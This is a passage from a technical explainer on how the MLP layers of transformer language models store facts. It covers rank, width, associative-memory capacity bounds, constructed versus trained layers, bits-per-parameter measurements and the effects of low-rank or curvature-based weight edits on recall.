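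Everett also compares the layer with the identity path around it, which keeps all d directions equally strong. Every nonlinear MLP layer in Everett's networks has lower effective rank than this path, and the residual connection restores part of the loss. Everett's claim that widening the layer preserves rank means that a wider layer loses less rank than a narrower one.

A network can keep nearly all of its Jacobian's rank by making its layers' outputs very small, but the layers then contribute little, so high Jacobian rank is not a goal in itself. The rank of H matters more for memory, but we can't tell from random weights how much of that rank a trained model uses.

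### Hidden width in trained language models

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained Llama-style models with about 70, 130 and 250 million parameters on web text and measured their hidden activations. They used eight hidden widths, from m = d to m = 8d.

The soft rank and hard rank were both calculated from the covariance matrix of each layer's hidden activations. The soft rank is the version of effective rank that uses squared singular values. The hard rank is the participation ratio, which depends mostly on the few directions with the most variance. The table gives some of the results for the largest model, where d is 768.

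| Hidden width m | Soft rank | Soft rank as a share of m | Hard rank | Hard rank as a share of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (d) | 221 | 29% | 20 | 2.6% |
| 1,536 (2d) | 655 | 43% | 65 | 4.2% |
| 3,072 (4d) | 717 | 23% | 29 | 0.9% |
| 6,144 (8d) | 1,777 | 29% | 80 | 1.3% |

Both measures are well below the width m, but soft rank grows much faster with width than hard rank does. Jha and Reagen fitted power laws, in which rank grows as m raised to an exponent. With an exponent of 1, doubling the width doubles the rank, and with an exponent of 0.5 it raises the rank by about 41 per cent. In the three models, the exponents were 0.88, 1.07 and 0.87 for soft rank, and 0.45, 0.60 and 0.41 for hard rank.

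They conclude that widening mostly adds directions with little variance, while the strongest directions saturate early. The data support the first claim better than the second. Between m = 4d and m = 8d, hard rank rose from 13 to 46 in the smallest model, from 25 to 53 in the middle one and from 29 to 80 in the largest. The growth is irregular, and in two of the three models the uncertainty range for the hard-rank exponent includes zero. But hard rank at least doubled in every model over this last part of the range, so it hasn't clearly saturated. These increases also make it hard to accept their suggestion that widening beyond about 2.67d to 4d gains little.

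The results also confirm that the nonlinearity can raise the rank of H above d in trained models. At m = 5d, the soft rank of H was 1,184 and 1,136 in the two larger models, where d was 768. Soft rank can't exceed ordinary rank, so the rank of H must have been above 768 in both.

Even when a layer's hard rank is low, the remaining directions can matter. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 on half of all tokens, another has an activation of 1 on one token in 10,000, and both are 0 otherwise. The first has a variance of 0.25 and the second about 0.0001, which is about 2,500 times smaller. The second neuron would hardly affect the hard rank, yet it could be essential for recalling a fact about an obscure person. Variance measures how much a direction is used across ordinary text, which is a poor guide to how much a rare fact depends on it.

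A trained layer can also lose most of its usable width. With Post-Norm, the 250-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 27.1 at m = d (lower is better). At m = 2.67d and 4d, nearly all the variance collapsed into one or two directions and perplexity rose above 1,400. When Jha and Reagen normalised the weights of the MLP layers, the collapse disappeared, and perplexity was 28.9 at m = d, 25.1 at 2.67d and 24.3 at 4d. Wider layers predicted text better once training was stable, though they also had more parameters. It is uncertain how well these measurements carry over to models with billions of parameters.

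### Layers that narrow first and then widen

Replacing a transformer's wide hidden layers with narrow ones tests whether it needs the width to perform well. In *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models*, Liao, Yi and colleagues (2026) replaced each ordinary MLP layer with several "hourglass" sub-layers in a row. Each sub-layer maps the residual stream down to a narrower hidden space and back up, then adds its output to the residual stream before the next one starts.

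Their most controlled comparison used models with 113 million parameters, d = 768 and 12 transformer blocks. Attention was the same in every model, and all the layers were gated.

| Design of each MLP layer | Total neurons per block | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One layer with m = 3,072 | 3,072 | 43.19 |
| Five sub-layers with m = 614 | 3,070 | 42.46 |
| Six sub-layers with m = 512 | 3,072 | 42.61 |
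| Eight sub-layers with m = 384 | 3,072 | 42.16 |
| Ten sub-layers with m = 307 | 3,070 | 42.38 |

All four hourglass versions did slightly better than the ordinary design. Liao and colleagues used a single random seed, so the small differences between the versions mean little. But the results give no sign that a narrow hidden layer hurts performance.

The total number of neurons hardly changes, however. If all the sub-layers received the same input, their outputs would sum to exactly the output of one ordinary layer containing all their neurons. The hourglass design differs because each sub-layer also receives what the earlier ones have added. The experiment therefore shows that 3,072 neurons don't need to operate in parallel in one wide layer, but not that fewer neurons would be enough.

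The arrangement also makes sense in terms of rank. A sub-layer with 307 neurons has a Jacobian of rank at most 307, well below d = 768. But the residual connection carries the other directions past the sub-layer, and different sub-layers can write to different directions. Ten sub-layers have more than enough neurons to cover all 768 directions.

Larger experiments did change the number of neurons. At 906 million parameters, the ordinary model had 24 blocks with d = 1,536 and m = 6,144. The hourglass model had 12 blocks with d = 2,496, and each block had four sub-layers with m = 2,016. The hourglass model therefore had about a third fewer neurons, 96,768 instead of 147,456, but each neuron's key and value were longer. Its MLP layers had slightly more parameters in total, 725 million instead of 679 million.

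The two models had almost the same perplexity, 26.06 for the hourglass and 26.00 for the ordinary one. The hourglass model's perplexity was 0.83 per cent higher at 3 billion parameters and 0.45 per cent lower at 8 billion. Its average accuracy on other tasks was slightly higher at all three sizes. At 8 billion, it was 70.6 per cent, compared with 70.1 for the ordinary model. Liao and colleagues also changed the depth, the width of the residual stream and the attention layers, so these results don't isolate the effect of the MLP shape. The averages don't show whether the models recall facts equally well.

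Other evidence on the hourglass shape is mixed. Liao and colleagues cite experiments by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Petty and colleagues (2024) in which language models did worse with it than with the ordinary shape. The difference may come from stacking several sub-layers or from other design choices. *Rethinking the shape convention of an MLP* (2025), which shares three of its four authors with the paper by Liao and colleagues, found that hourglass networks gave better results for their size on generative tasks. As parameter counts grew, the best designs became deeper, with wider residual connections and narrower hidden layers. These networks map the input into the wide space once, before the stack of MLP layers. This mapping could stay at its random initial values with almost no loss of performance, but that result doesn't show whether the up-projection inside each layer could also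 be frozen.

One of Liao and colleagues' comparisons suggests that a wide residual stream can help more than a wide hidden layer. They trained models of 403 million parameters while keeping the final output matrix fixed. An ordinary model with d = 1,408 and m = 2,112 had a lower loss than one with d = 1,024 and m = 4,096, and an hourglass model with d = 1,952 had a lower loss than either. The advantage may come partly from a wider residual stream letting more of the training signal through the output matrix. But the model with d = 1,408 had an expansion ratio of only 1.5, below Everett's threshold even for an ungated ReLU layer. A model can therefore learn well with less expansion than that threshold, which applies to the MLP layer's Jacobian without the identity path around it.

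## How many facts can an MLP layer hold, and does rank set the limit?

An MLP layer can hold more facts than its rank, because the model only has to score the right answer above every wrong one, which takes much less rank than reproducing a stored vector exactly. In the smallest Llama 3 model, each weight matrix in an MLP layer has rank at most 4,096, and the hidden activations have rank at most 14,336. This would limit one layer to 14,336 facts, and all 32 layers to fewer than half a million, only if every fact needed an independent direction.

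### A memory made of one matrix

The simplest memory is a single matrix with no nonlinearity. Take F facts, each with a key k_i and a value v_i of length 1, and add up their outer products:

W = Σ v_i k_iᵀ

This is a linear associative memory. Multiplying W by the key of fact j gives

W k_j = v_j + Σ (k_i · k_j) v_i

where the sum runs over all the other facts. The first term is the right value, and the sum is interference. If the keys are perpendicular, there is no interference, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular keys. Random keys are nearly perpendicular. With d = 4,096, their dot products are typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so each of the other facts adds roughly a 64th of its value to the output.

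With 100,000 random facts, these small contributions add up to a vector about five times as long as the right value, so the output looks very little like v_j. The memory still works if the model reads the output by taking its dot product with every candidate value. The interference spreads over 4,096 dimensions, and little of it points towards any particular candidate. The right value scores about 1, and interference changes a typical score by about

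√F / d = 316 / 4,096 ≈ 0.08

Even the highest of the 99,999 wrong scores is usually only about a third. A matrix of rank 4,096 can therefore hold 100,000 facts.

Interference grows with the square root of the number of facts, F, so adding facts eventually causes errors. More facts also mean more wrong candidates, which raises the chance that one of them scores unusually high. Together, these effects limit F to a value where F log F is roughly proportional to d², the number of weights in the matrix.

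In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved a version of this result for random keys and values, with a larger logarithmic factor. They also proved that a matrix of rank r can hold about r × d associations, again up to logarithmic factors. Rank therefore limits a linear memory, but each unit of rank allows roughly d facts. In their low-rank construction, a fixed random matrix first reduces the key to r numbers, and a second matrix stores the facts.

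This capacity depends on the keys overlapping. If each key has its own coordinate, as in the toy example of Michael Jordan, the memory can store only d associations. The result also assumes that no two keys share a value. If every athlete instead plays either basketball or baseball, all the interference falls on two values rather than spreading over 100,000. It changes the difference between their scores by about √(F/d), or 5, which is much larger than the signal. Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity can then be as low as d. Many real facts have this form, since thousands of people share a profession or a country of birth.

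### Full rank is enough for exact recall

In an MLP layer, the down-projection reads the hidden activations instead of the keys themselves. As explained earlier, if the activations H of F keys have rank F, some down-projection produces any F outputs we choose. With the chosen values as the columns of a matrix V, one such down-projection is

W_down = V (HᵀH)⁻¹ Hᵀ

Every key then returns exactly its own value, with no interference.

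This requires at least as many neurons as facts. It also uses d weights in the down-projection for each fact, because an exact output consists of d numbers. Even if we could adjust all 3md weights of a gated layer freely, they could fix at most about 3m exact outputs, or 43,000 for a Llama layer. A layer can hold more facts than that only if some of its outputs are approximate.

### One hundred keys on a circle

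A layer of rank 2 can give the right value the highest score for each of 100 keys. For example, the keys can be spaced evenly around a unit circle, 3.6 degrees apart, with each key as its own value. If the layer returns its input unchanged, each value's score is the cosine of its angle from the key. The right value scores 1, and the two nearest wrong values score cos 3.6°, or about 0.998.

The right value always gets the highest score, so all 100 associations are correct, even though the 100 by 100 matrix of scores has rank two. If we required a score of 1 for the right value and 0 for every other, the matrix would need rank 100. A full-rank H is therefore sufficient for storing 100 facts, but it isn't necessary when only the highest score counts.

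The drawback is a small margin, which is the gap between the right score and the highest wrong one. With F keys on the circle, the margin is about 20/F², or 0.002 for 100 keys and 0.00002 for 1,000. Small margins make the memory sensitive to noise. With 100 keys, a disturbance of length 0.032 can move a key past the midpoint between two values, so the layer returns the neighbouring value.

The example also relies on a convenient mapping. Suppose we shuffle the values at random, so that key 1 should return value 57 and key 2 value 8. An invertible linear map of the plane either preserves the keys' order around the circle or reverses it, so it can produce only the 100 rotations and 100 reflections, out of 100! ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible rearrangements. A linear map that isn't invertible collapses the plane onto a line or a point, which leaves at most two different answers.

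A nonlinear layer can represent the random mapping. If the hidden activations of the 100 keys have rank 100, we can find a down-projection that sends each key to whichever point on the circle we choose. The outputs and the scores still have rank two, and the margin is still 0.002. So the linear map failed because its four weights couldn't express enough different mappings, not because its outputs had low rank.

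### Counting the possible mappings

The number of weights sets a limit that applies to every design. If each of F keys can have any of F values, there are F^F possible mappings. A layer with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings, and each setting computes only one mapping. To be able to store every mapping, the layer therefore needs

bP ≥ F log₂ F

Storing F facts, each with V possible values, takes F log₂ V bits. With a million facts and a million possible values, that is about 20 bits per fact and 20 million bits in total. A fact that is a choice among three sports takes about 1.6 bits.

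In the circle example, the four 16-bit weights can hold only 64 bits in total, while specifying a random rearrangement of 100 values takes log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits, so no arrangement of the keys and values would let the weights store one.

A real MLP layer may not be able to come close to this bound, so several groups have tried to write down weights that do.

### From one matrix to an MLP layer

Nichani and colleagues extended the linear memory to ungated MLP layers. In the simplest form of their construction, the up-projection is random and the down-projection carries the facts. The layer's output is then approximately

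Σ (k_i · x)^p v_i

where p is a whole number that depends on the construction. This is the linear memory with each dot product raised to a power. The right key has a dot product of 1, which stays at 1, while a dot product of 1/64 falls to 1/4,096 for p = 2. The nonlinearity thus suppresses interference, provided the layer has enough neurons to approximate the power well. The resulting capacity is about md facts, up to logarithmic factors, compared with d² for a square matrix.

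For technical reasons, the full proof uses a different construction, which starts from random weights and makes small changes to them. If a neuron's key changes from w to w + εu, where ε is small, its activation becomes approximately

σ(w · x) + ε σ′(w · x)(u · x)

The second term has the form of a gated neuron, with w in the gate and u in the up-projection. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a gated baseline in which the gate and down-projection are random and the up-projection stores the facts. The same line of theory therefore allows either placement.

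The theorem is a weak guarantee for a real layer. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculate that it requires about (log F)¹¹ times as many weights as the counting bound. With natural logarithms, this factor is over a trillion for a million facts. Experimental results were much better. Nichani and colleagues trained small memories and recorded the largest number of associations they could store with at least 99 per cent accuracy. They found that md grew in proportion to F log F, as the counting bound would suggest.

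They also analysed a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. It had to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and return the right answer. The model could reach 100 per cent accuracy if either layer had enough weights for all the facts, so capacity alone gives no reason to expect facts in MLP layers rather than attention layers. All these results assume fixed embeddings, but a model that trains its embeddings can store some of the facts there.

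### A construction with the facts in the up-projection

Dugan and colleagues built a gated layer in which only the up-projection, not the gate or down-projection, depends on which key goes with which value.

A small case shows how this can work with fewer neurons than facts. Let d = 3, and let each key have a 1 in one position, a −1 in another and a 0 in the third, which gives six keys. The layer has three neurons, and it should return an arbitrary number for each key. With ReLU on the gate, we can make neuron 1 respond only to keys whose first coordinate is 1. These are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). If we want the outputs 5 and 7 for these keys, neuron 1 needs the up-projection row (0, −5, −7), because

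(0, −5, −7) · (1, −1, 0) = 5 and (0, −5, −7) · (1, 0, −1) = 7

The other two neurons handle the remaining four keys in the same way, and the down-projection adds up the three activations. So three neurons store six numbers without error. In general, d neurons store d(d − 1) numbers, which is about 16.8 million for d = 4,096.

The hidden activations H have rank at most three here, yet the layer can produce any six numbers. This doesn't contradict the full-rank argument, which covers what the down-projection can do with a fixed H. In this construction, H depends on the facts because the up-projection is chosen to fit them.

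For general keys, Dugan and colleagues choose a random gate and solve a system of linear equations for the up-projection. To store one number per key, the system has a solution for almost all sets of keys if and only if

d × (rank of the gate's activations) ≥ F

and the same condition holds for every subset of the keys. For 100,000 keys and d = 4,096, the gate's activations need a rank of only 25. Each neuron contributes d adjustable weights, so one direction in the gate's activations is enough for about d facts.

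A value in a language model is a vector of d numbers. Storing all d would take as many parameters as exact recall with the down-projection, so the construction gives each value a short code instead. It computes the code by multiplying a suitable output vector by a random matrix, and uses the same matrix to expand the code in the down-projection. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so the right value still gets the highest score. The code's length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of values.

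This limits the down-projection's rank to the length of the code, so the outputs for all F facts lie in a space with that many dimensions. The rank of the outputs can therefore grow as slowly as log F as F grows without limit, provided the layer has enough neurons.

How long the code must be depends on how easy the values are to tell apart. Dugan and colleagues call this property decodability and define it as

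ρ = max min cos(u_i, v_i − v_j)

The maximum is over possible output vectors u_i, and the minimum is over all pairs of a right value v_i and a wrong value v_j. ρ is about 0.71 for a large set of perpendicular values and 0.031 for the 100 values on the circle. The construction needs a number of weights proportional to F log V / ρ². In experiments, ρ also predicted the size of trained MLPs that could store a fixed number of facts, explaining over 97 per cent of the variation.

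For random values on a sphere, the construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the earlier baseline, but MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer than the construction. Keeping the two-stage design but training both stages narrowed this gap to about 4 times. Much of the inefficiency therefore came from the hand-written weights rather than the short codes.

### A construction with the facts in the down-projection

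Garcia and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the previous one, later found a simpler recipe. The layer has a gate and an up-projection but no activation function:

y = W_down (W_up x ⊙ W_gate x)

Both W_up and W_gate are random. Write h(x) for the hidden activations they produce. The down-projection is a linear associative memory that uses h(k_i) as the key for fact i:

W_down = Σ v_i h(k_i)ᵀ

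Substituting this into the first equation gives, apart from a constant scale factor,

y = Σ K(k_i, x) v_i, where K(k_i, x) = h(k_i) · h(x)

The function K, called a kernel, measures how similar the input x is to each stored key k_i. With suitably scaled random weights, its average value is (k_i · x)², which is the power used in Nichani and colleagues' construction with p = 2.

With a limited number of neurons, K differs from this average by about 1/√m, or 0.008 for m = 14,336. This random error is much larger than 1/4,096, so it is now the main source of interference, but it is still about half the linear memory's interference of 1/64. With 100,000 facts and Llama's dimensions, the typical disturbance to a score is √(F/md) ≈ 0.04, compared with 0.08 for the linear memory.

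For random keys and values, Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest margin over all facts is at least

1 − C √(F log F / md)

where C is a constant. The margin stays positive as long as md is larger than C² F log F. The number of weights therefore grows at the same rate as in the counting bound. The match is not quite as close in bits, because the proof needs weights whose precision grows with log d, which adds another logarithmic factor to the total.

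They also show how rank enters. Each key has a similarity of about 1 with itself, so the eigenvalues of the F by F matrix of similarities add up to about F. The hidden activations have m coordinates, so at most m of these eigenvalues are nonzero, and their squares must add up to at least F²/m. The diagonal of the matrix accounts for only F of this total. The rest comes from similarities between different keys, so the sum of a key's squared similarities with all the others must average at least

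F/m − 1

When F is at most m, this minimum is zero or less, so exact recall is possible. With 100,000 facts and 14,336 neurons, the minimum is about 6. Rank determines when interference becomes unavoidable and how quickly it grows, but the layer can still answer correctly until the interference exceeds the margin. For random keys and values, Garcia and colleagues conclude that no rank-m kernel that is independent of the values can have a much better margin than theirs. This result doesn't cover Dugan and colleagues' construction, in which the up-projection adapts to the values, and it may not cover trained layers either.

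The 2026 paper also proves that any MLP layer is a memory of this kind once one rescales its hidden activations to remove their correlations. The proof assumes that the activations span the hidden space. Like the earlier key-value identities, this result holds for random weights, so it is not evidence that a trained layer stores facts.

### How close constructed layers come to trained ones

Garcia and colleagues tested three versions of their construction on random mappings with up to 16,384 facts. The first is the plain version described above. The second rescales the hidden activations to reduce the overlap between keys, and it showed the predicted F log F growth. The third also adjusts the gate and the up-projection to the facts by solving two least-squares problems.

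This third version needed about 6 to 10 times as many weights as an MLP trained by gradient descent, and the earlier baseline needed 10 to 104 times as many as the third version. All three matrices in the third version depend on the facts, so these figures don't describe a layer whose facts are all in the down-projection.

Real keys and values are less evenly spread than random ones, which lowers capacity. To test this, Garcia and colleagues took the inputs and outputs of a middle MLP layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, processing Wikipedia text. The number of weights needed still grew roughly as F log F for sets of 512 to 16,384 pairs. But each input kept the output that the original layer had given it, so similar inputs may have had similar outputs, and the circle example shows how much easier such a mapping can be than a random one. The pairs also came from ordinary words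 in running text, so they didn't necessarily represent facts.

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) studied whether training finds them. In the most favourable settings, a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent reached a capacity of about md, with m close to d². The MLPs in language models are far narrower, with m usually only a few times d.

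### Noise from the attention layer

In a transformer, an MLP layer never receives a perfectly clean key, because attention mixes in information from other tokens. Garcia and colleagues studied this with sequences that contain one key among irrelevant tokens. They trained the attention layer to pass on the key, then froze it and inserted trained MLPs of different widths, each meant to store 2,048 facts.

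On clean keys, an MLP gives the correct output for every key as soon as its smallest margin is above zero. Inside the transformer, accuracy was lower until the margin was clearly positive, and the noise increased with the number of irrelevant tokens. A layer at the limit of its capacity is therefore of little use to the rest of the network.

The amount of noise the construction tolerates shrinks as it stores more facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a blog post about the same work, put the limit at

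√(d / (F log F))

for keys of length 1, ignoring constants. With d = 4,096, this is about 0.06 for 100,000 facts and 0.017 for a million. Widening the hidden layer doesn't raise this limit, although it does increase the number of facts the layer can hold.

Inside a transformer, the best constructed layers needed at most 3 times as many weights as trained ones. This gap was smaller than for isolated layers, possibly because some trained MLPs store facts with small margins and lose accuracy when the keys are noisy. In a related experiment on book titles and authors, an MLP trained only to give the right author the highest score was 100 per cent accurate by itself but about 90 per cent accurate inside the transformer. Training it to reproduce the author's whole vector avoided this drop in accuracy.

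Garcia and colleagues restricted these transformers in unusual ways. They froze some of the attention layer's matrices and removed the residual connection around it to stop the layer from memorising answers. They also required the model to keep working when they replaced the MLP with one that held different facts. When they dropped that requirement and measured accuracy on the original facts, most designs stored 2 to 8 times as many facts with the same number of MLP weights. The attention layer seems to have stored some of the facts, which agrees with Nichani and colleagues' analysis.

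In an earlier test, Dugan and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between capacity and usability. Rescaling the values before storing them could make the constructed layer up to 32 times smaller. But it also made the layer's output more sensitive to small changes in the input, so the layer was harder for the transformer to use.

### Bits per parameter in trained models

Another approach is to train language models on data containing a known amount of information and measure how much they retain. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography included a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, in sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

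Because the attributes were random, we can calculate how many bits each contains. A birth city chosen from 200 has log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and a birth date chosen from 67,200 has about 16. The place of work adds nothing, because it follows from the employer. One person's attributes contain about 47 bits in total. Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's prediction errors to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

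After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and shapes. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1 bit per parameter, and models with gated MLP layers stored 1.3 times less. Quantizing the trained weights to 8 bits had no effect on capacity, but quantizing them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Models without any MLP layers also came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so this capacity is clearly not specific to MLP layers. The result doesn't show where a model with both attention and MLP layers stores its facts.

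In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation using sequences of random tokens instead of facts. They counted memorised information as the number of bits saved by using the model's predictions to encode the data. As the dataset grew, this saving rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

The average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for models trained with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9 per cent. The counting bound allows up to 16 or 32 bits per parameter, so most of the theoretical capacity is unused. One reason is that training has to find the weights in small steps, and many different settings compute nearly the same function.

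*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The true range may be wider, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test with its own small transformers and found only 0.78 bits. Morris and colleagues' estimate counts any improvement in predicting a sequence the model has seen, while Allen-Zhu and Li's counts facts learned from many differently worded sentences, so theirs is more relevant to factual recall.

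### A layer of 176 million weights

One MLP layer in the smallest Llama 3 model has d = 4,096, m = 14,336 and 176 million weights. To estimate its capacity, we assume that it stores only facts, that the bits-per-parameter figures for whole models also apply to a single layer, and that each fact has one of a million equally likely answers. Each fact then takes 19.9 bits. At 2 bits per weight, the layer can store 352 million bits, enough for 17.7 million facts.

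| Assumption | Number of facts | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outputs, adjusting only the down-projection | 14,336 | rank of the hidden activations |
| Exact outputs, adjusting all the weights | at most about 43,000 | number of weights, at d per fact |
| Plain construction of Garcia and colleagues | roughly 500,000 | margin |
| 1 bit per weight (100 exposures) | 8.8 million | measured capacity |
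| 2 bits per weight (1,000 exposures) | 17.7 million | measured capacity |
| 3.6 bits per weight (random sequences) | 31.8 million | measured capacity |
| 16 bits per weight | 141 million | counting bound |

The figure for the plain construction is a rough estimate that assumes the interference is normally distributed and every answer must be right. It is low partly because two-thirds of the weights are in the random up-projection and gate, which store no facts.

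Rank sets the limit only in the first row, where each fact needs its own direction in the hidden activations. The measured capacity at 1,000 exposures is over 1,200 times larger than that limit. At that capacity, the layer would have to store facts in superposition, with every neuron contributing to many facts.

The estimate of 8.8 million facts could be too low, since real answers are often partly predictable. A French person was probably born in a French town, for example, so a real fact may take far fewer than 20 bits. But the estimate could also be too high, because the layer has to process grammar and everything else in the text, and most facts appear among a lot of less useful material. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk text, the models' capacity for the biographies at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. The same reduction would leave the layer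 with about 440,000 facts, which is still about 30 per neuron.

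## What happens to facts when MLP weights lose rank or get a low-rank change?

Capacity estimates describe what a layer could hold. To find out what trained weights actually hold, researchers have removed directions from MLP matrices and checked which facts the model loses. They have also added single directions to see whether the model learns something new.

### Cutting the small singular values

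One would expect a model to recall fewer facts after losing most of the rank of one of its matrices. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that it can recall more. Their method, LASER, replaces one weight matrix of a trained model with a low-rank approximation and involves no further training. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of outer products:

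W = Σ s_i u_i v_iᵀ

The s_i are the singular values in descending order, and v_i and u_i are their input and output directions. The sum of the first r terms is the closest rank-r matrix to W. For the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the best rank-one approximation has 1.5 in every position, so it maps (1, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 1).

Sharma and colleagues tried this on the MLP matrices in every layer, keeping between 1 and 90 per cent of the full rank. For each task, they used a fifth of the questions to choose the best reduction and tested it on the rest. Their main test of recall was CounterFact, a set of about 20,000 facts such as the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux (French).

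| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Layer of the best cut | Rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 17.3% | 19.3% | 9th of 12 | 80% |
| GPT-J | 13.1% | 24.0% | 28th of 28 | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.6% | 37.6% | 29th of 32 | 5% |

For GPT-J, 1 per cent of the rank is about 40 of 4,096 directions, although a caption in the paper gives 4. Cutting the rank of several MLP matrices at once raised GPT-J's accuracy to 29.2 per cent. Cutting the rank of the up-projection raised perplexity on ordinary text only slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0.

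The search covered three models and eight tasks, and in 20 of the 24 combinations the best cut was to the matrix that receives the layer's input. In GPT-J this is the up-projection. Llama 2's gated layers have two input matrices, but the paper's notation has only one, so it is unclear whether the cut was to the gate or the up-projection. Llama 2's best cuts were all in its last eight layers, and most of GPT-J's were in its last four. RoBERTa showed no such pattern. Cuts to GPT-J's early MLP layers made recall worse, and attention matrices could lose much of their rank with little effect.

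GPT-J's training data are public, so Sharma and colleagues counted how many training documents mention both the subject and the answer of each fact. Reducing the rank improved accuracy most on the facts with the fewest such documents.

Their explanation is that the components with small singular values had been overriding the right answer. On questions that GPT-J got right only after they removed these components, the original model had usually answered with a word such as "the" or "of". When they kept only these components, the model gave either frequent words like these or a wrong answer of the right type, such as a different language.

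Low rank may not be essential to the gain, however. Deleting the matrix sometimes improved recall, though less than reducing its rank did. Setting the matrix's smallest individual weights to zero, which doesn't target rank, improved GPT-J's recall similarly. Much of the gain may therefore come from weakening a late MLP layer by any means.

A rank reduction that improves recall can't have removed the facts the model now recalls. But the remaining 40 directions may not hold them, because earlier layers could already have added the answer to the residual stream.

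### Frequent words that compete with the answer

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) examined where the competing words come from in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. They compared Pythia 1B's predictions for the prompt "Madrid is located in" before and after LASER rank reduction.

| | "the" | "Spain" | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.499 | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| After the cut | 0.027 | 0.300 | 0.002 |

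The full model gets the country right here. It completes the sentence as "Madrid is located in the north of Spain", and it answers "Spain" if the prompt ends with "in the country of". This raises a doubt about the CounterFact results, because Sharma and colleagues scored only the first token that GPT-J produced but allowed Llama 2 up to ten. That difference could help explain why GPT-J gained 11 percentage points and Llama 2 only 2. It can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-J also gained 14 points on Wikidata questions where it was allowed ten tokens.

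To see how the competition arises, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial task. Half the time, a trigger symbol was followed by an answer that the model could find earlier in the sequence. The other half, it was followed by a noise symbol that was the same in every sequence. The trained model correctly gave the noise symbol a probability of about 0.5. Removing the second MLP layer raised the probability of the right answer to about 0.98. That layer had learned the fixed association between trigger and noise, while attention had learned to find the answer in the sequence.

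The fixed association is also easier to learn. In a simplified version of the model, Chen and colleagues prove that the MLP layer can learn it in one training step from a few examples, while attention needs more examples as the vocabulary grows. Pythia 1B learned in the same order, predicting "the" after about 10 training steps and "Spain" much later.

The artificial task tests copying from the prompt, so it can't show where a model stores facts that the prompt doesn't contain. But its result fits the earlier finding that MLP layers at the end of the prompt favour words that are likely regardless of the subject. LASER's rank cuts in late layers would mainly weaken this contribution.

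The benefit also depends on the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a cut raised the accuracy of the small model Phi-3 from 56.0 to 66.1 per cent when the prompt had one worked example. With eight examples, Phi-3's accuracy fell slightly, from 82.7 to 82.3 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 56.0 to 53.8 per cent. Worked examples already show the model what kind of answer to give, which leaves less for the cut to improve.

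### Cutting the directions that few texts use

A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches a direction, not how often the model uses it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses directions by the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply prediction errors grow when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised text, the curvature is high in a few directions, but these differ from text to text, so their average curvature over many texts is low. Directions that many texts share have a higher average.

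To estimate the curvature, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B. For each matrix W they recorded the inputs a and the gradients g of the loss at its output. Let v_j and μ_j be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the average of a aᵀ, and let u_i and λ_i be those of the average of g gᵀ. Then

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

and the average curvature for the pair (i, j) is approximately λ_i μ_j. They kept the pairs with the highest curvature, up to 60 per cent of the total, and set C_ij to zero for the rest.

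Removing low-curvature directions from a weight matrix doesn't necessarily lower its rank. Suppose W is a 2 by 2 matrix and both sets of eigenvalues are 4 and 1. Multiplying one eigenvalue from each set gives the four pairs curvatures of 16, 4, 4 and 1. Dropping the pair with curvature 1 leaves a coefficient matrix with rows (C₁₁, C₁₂) and (C₂₁, 0), which still has rank two unless C₁₂ or C₂₁ is zero. The edited matrices in OLMo also kept their full rank.

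Merullo and colleagues made this edit to the gate and up-projection in layers 23 to 25. The table gives the model's performance after the edit as a share of its original performance.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

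The second row serves as a control because its questions also ask for facts, but the prompt contains the answers. The edit hardly changed performance on them, so the larger loss on questions answered from memory is probably a loss of recall rather than general ability. The edit did make the model somewhat worse overall, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

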